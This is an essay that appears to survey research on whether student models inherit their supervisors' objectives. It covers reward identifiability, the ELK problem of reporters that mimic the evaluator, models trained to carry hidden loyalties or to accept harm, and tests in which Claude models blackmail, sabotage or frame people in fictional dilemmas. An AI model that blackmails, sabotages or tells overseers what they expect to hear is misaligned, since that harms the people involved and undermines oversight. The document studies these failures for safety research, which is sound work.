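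Data from days with two different values of $q$ would be enough to recover both rewards. The choice probabilities on each day show how much the shortcut is worth compared with the main road, which gives two equations for the two unknown rewards. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an observer who can choose the environments needs only a small number of them to recover the reward as fully as theory allows. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which observing several experts with the same reward, each in a different environment, determines that reward up to an added constant. The premise that the data determine the objective is therefore much more plausible when they come from varied environments. Ordinary imitation data come from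 whatever situations the supervisor happened to meet, and an expert may avoid the situations that would be most informative.

### When the supervisor may be irrational

All these results assume that the supervisor is reasonably good at pursuing its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases. With a suitable planner, any reward fits any behaviour. At least three trivial pairs always fit:

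- a reward of zero, with a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour
- a reward of 1 for each action the agent actually takes and 0 for any other, with a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward
- the negative of that reward, with a planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward

Observing the agent in more environments does not rule out these pairs. A preference for simple explanations doesn't either, because the trivial pairs are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that reversing both the planner and the reward in any sensible pair gives another that is about equally simple. This argument is semi-formal, since the length of a description depends on the language used. They conclude that an observer must make assumptions about what the agent values or how it plans.

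The problem is less serious for a student than for someone trying to infer the supervisor's reward. A student that copies the planner and reward together acts as the supervisor does, regardless of how its behaviour is split between them. The sign ambiguity of tanh units is similar, since two networks can compute the same function even if a unit's output rises with some reward in one and falls with it in the other. The split between planner and reward matters if later training makes the student a better planner than its supervisor, because its behaviour then depends on which reward it has stored.

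### What general competence reveals

A result about knowledge supports the opposite conclusion. Richens and colleagues proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's choices alone. Their agent receives goals of up to $n$ steps as input and achieves each one at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would.

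Suppose the agent can try an action 50 times. The observer offers it a choice of two goals: a certain outcome should follow at most $k$ times, or more than $k$ times. A competent agent goes for the likelier one. As the observer raises $k$, the agent's choice switches near the number of times the outcome usually occurs, and dividing that number by 50 gives an estimate of the outcome's probability. If $P$ is the true probability and $\hat P$ the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

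$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If an outcome has probability 0.5, an agent that performs perfectly on goals of 51 steps reveals that probability to within 0.1, as does an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent on goals of 501 steps. The error bound is less informative for rare outcomes. If the probability is 0.001, the bound for the first agent is about 0.006, six times the probability, so that agent may have learned almost nothing about the outcome.

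In experiments with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the environment with low average error, even though their trained agents failed completely at some goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a version of the theorem that requires competence only on average, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that cannot observe everything. However, Richens and colleagues showed that nothing about the environment can be inferred from the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) constructs wrong models that fit the behaviour of an agent that is competent only in some areas.

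None of this carries over directly to goals. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that in a related theorem about causal models, the utility is given and the behaviour reveals the model. Similarly, the observer supplies the goals in Richens and colleagues' proof, so the theorem does not establish what the agent would pursue on its own. They describe their result as the missing member of a set of three: a goal and a world model determine behaviour, behaviour and a world model give information about the goal, and behaviour and a goal determine the world model. Fully recovering a goal requires observing behaviour in several environments, while recovering the environment requires observing behaviour under several goals.

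We can test an agent's competence at goals we set, but to test its competence at an unknown goal, we would first have to know the goal. A theorem about goals would therefore have to assume the agent's goal, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour cannot establish. This suggests that imitation transfers knowledge more reliably than objectives. A student that matched a general agent's choices across many goals would have to contain the same world model, because the observer could extract it from the student just as from the agent.

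### What training finds when the data fit two explanations

If the training data are consistent with more than one objective, what the student learns depends on which solution training tends to find. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a well-studied example, in which a network learns to drive from images that include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking from the light instead of from a pedestrian in the road. It then has a low training error but fails to brake on its own, because the light comes on only after someone has braked. A network trained without the dashboard in its images drives well.

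The same thing happens without an artificial light. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving simulator where one network also received the car's recent path. It predicted the expert's actions on held-out data better than a network without this history, with a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99 (lower is better). When the networks drove, the one with the history had almost twice as many collisions and covered about half the distance. The network that better imitated the expert on the expert's own data had therefore learned less about what the expert was responding to.

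More data of the same kind may not help. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a robot network that could match part of its training target exactly through the shortcut of copying its input. Training on human preferences can fail similarly. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports experiments on three robot tasks in which reward models learned the wrong causes even from large numbers of preferences.

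De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to intervene. They trained one network to represent a different policy for each possible set of causes, then asked the expert what to do in situations where these policies disagreed most. If no expert was available, they let the policies act and compared the rewards they earned. Querying the expert this way required far fewer answers than a standard method that queries the expert throughout training. Like using varied environments to identify a reward, intervening works because it provides data on which the competing explanations disagree.

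These failures concern the causes of single actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports a failure involving whole goals, in agents trained by reinforcement learning instead of imitation. On levels where the intended goal and a proxy goal led to different behaviour, some agents did badly at the intended goal but well at the proxy, even though the researchers had never used the proxy in training. So even a student that stays competent in a new situation may not have acquired its supervisor's objective.

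### Human supervisors

No student network has the same form as a human supervisor, so its units cannot match the supervisor's one for one. At most, the student could develop a component that plays the same role as a human goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that language models absorb human goals, including self-preservation, because predicting text by people requires predicting what people with goals would write. That is a good reason to expect a model to represent human goals, but a weaker reason to expect any one of them to guide its actions in general, since the text comes from many people with different goals and the prompt affects whose behaviour the model continues.

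Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a similar gap between representing what a person thinks and reporting what is true. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Its developers add a reporter that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and train it on cases simple enough for people to judge. The reporter could learn to be a *direct translator*, which converts the model's own knowledge into an answer, or a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would answer after watching the video. The two agree on every case that people judge correctly. But if a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing it in front of the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator says it is safe.

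Both reporters have the same training loss if the human labels contain no mistakes. If the labels do contain mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an agent robustly capable if it does as well as possible on its training objective, even when the environment changes. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that favours neither honest agents nor simulators may produce either. The same reasoning applies to goals in general. When two goals have the same best actions throughout training but very different ones elsewhere, training that does not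 favour one capable agent over another may produce an agent with the wrong goal.

Real training is more likely to produce some solutions than others, which limits what the theorems imply in practice. Burns and colleagues' strong students did not reproduce many of their weak supervisors' mistakes, so they were not perfect simulators. But the theorems do not show that training favours the honest solution. The same choice arises for values. A student trained on human judgements can learn what people approve of simply because this helps it predict the labels, and a system with almost any objective could use that knowledge.

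### Students tested in new situations

Recent experiments avoid some of these difficulties by building supervisors with known tendencies. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B to make opposite choices in the same 22 scenarios. One version became more willing to accept harm to people to complete a task, and the other became less willing. Both versions then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen trained other models as students on the correct answers, then tested them on new dilemmas in which an AI manager must choose between its operational goal and avoiding a risk of harm to people.

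The harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 25 per cent of these dilemmas, the harm-avoiding teacher in 56 per cent, and the original model in 51 per cent. The students shifted in the same directions:

| Student | Harm avoided after harm-accepting teacher | Harm avoided after harm-avoiding teacher | Gap in percentage points | Gap without divergence tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 59% | 27.7 | 19.6 |
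| Granite-4.1-8B | 28% | 52% | 23.5 | 9.5 |

Divergence tokens, about 2 per cent of the text, are those where the two teachers would have chosen differently. Leaving them out of the training loss narrowed the gap, while leaving out the same number of random tokens did not. The signal is therefore concentrated in a few ordinary-looking tokens, though not confined to them.

This transfer resembles subliminal learning, but it worked between different model families and affected decisions with little surface resemblance to the training questions. It was less consistent when the teachers came from a Mistral model, with one student showing almost no difference. The students showed no consistent change in how often they complied with harmful requests, but their Qwen teachers had not changed significantly on those tests either, so this result isn't evidence against transfer. It suggests that the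 students acquired a particular way of weighing harm against success rather than a general objective of preventing harm.

Students can also acquire a tendency from a teacher that did not write the training text. Tang and Yen found a smaller shift in the same direction when students wrote their own answers and the teacher only scored them. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) likewise found that the teacher determined the direction of the change even when another model wrote the responses. With a misaligned teacher, the students became more misaligned but did not reach the teacher's rate of misalignment.

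Training on open demonstrations of a tendency also carries over to new cases. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) prompted a Claude model to play an assistant with a hidden tendency, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the resulting conversations. In newly generated scenarios, the trained models showed these tendencies more strongly than the original Llama. The researchers told the models during testing that they were the assistant from the training conversations, so the result may partly reflect a learned role.

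These experiments measure choices, so they cannot show whether the student copied the structure behind them. The best evidence on structure comes from Blank and colleagues, who found that student networks copied steering vectors from both steered and prompted teachers. The copied vectors affected the students' behaviour as they had the teachers'. But this does not establish that a student can copy an objective, because a steering vector pushes in one direction, while an objective has to favour different actions in different situations.

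### Training on reasons

If many objectives fit the same actions, a supervisor could also supply its reasons. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude. Their main tests put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something of this kind in 22 per cent of runs.

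Researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the test, in which the AI behaved well. For a second version, they generated the answers using a prompt that encouraged the AI to think about its ethics, then removed those instructions before training. These answers more often gave reasons. In a third dataset, quite unlike the test, a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act.

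| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

In a separate, broader audit of misaligned behaviour, the model trained on advice also did better overall than the models trained on similar dilemmas. There was a similar pattern among earlier production models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on cases like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

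This fits the analysis of rewards. An AI that declines to blackmail someone might be following a rule about blackmail, avoiding situations that look like tests, or respecting the people involved. Its actions in similar situations do not distinguish these possibilities, but an explanation can, much as a comparison between outcomes rules out reward B. However, the experiment does not show that the reasons themselves caused the result. Before training, Claude rewrote the advice to follow the constitution more closely. Without that step the rate was 19 per cent, so the advice format alone had little effect. The rewriting could have improved the answers in other ways, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot fully explain why their methods work.

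They also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, which cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent without using any examples of the test situation. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and a gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. In one of the sabotage tests, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The models had learned a lot about Claude's values, but part of that was still knowledge about a character rather than about themselves.
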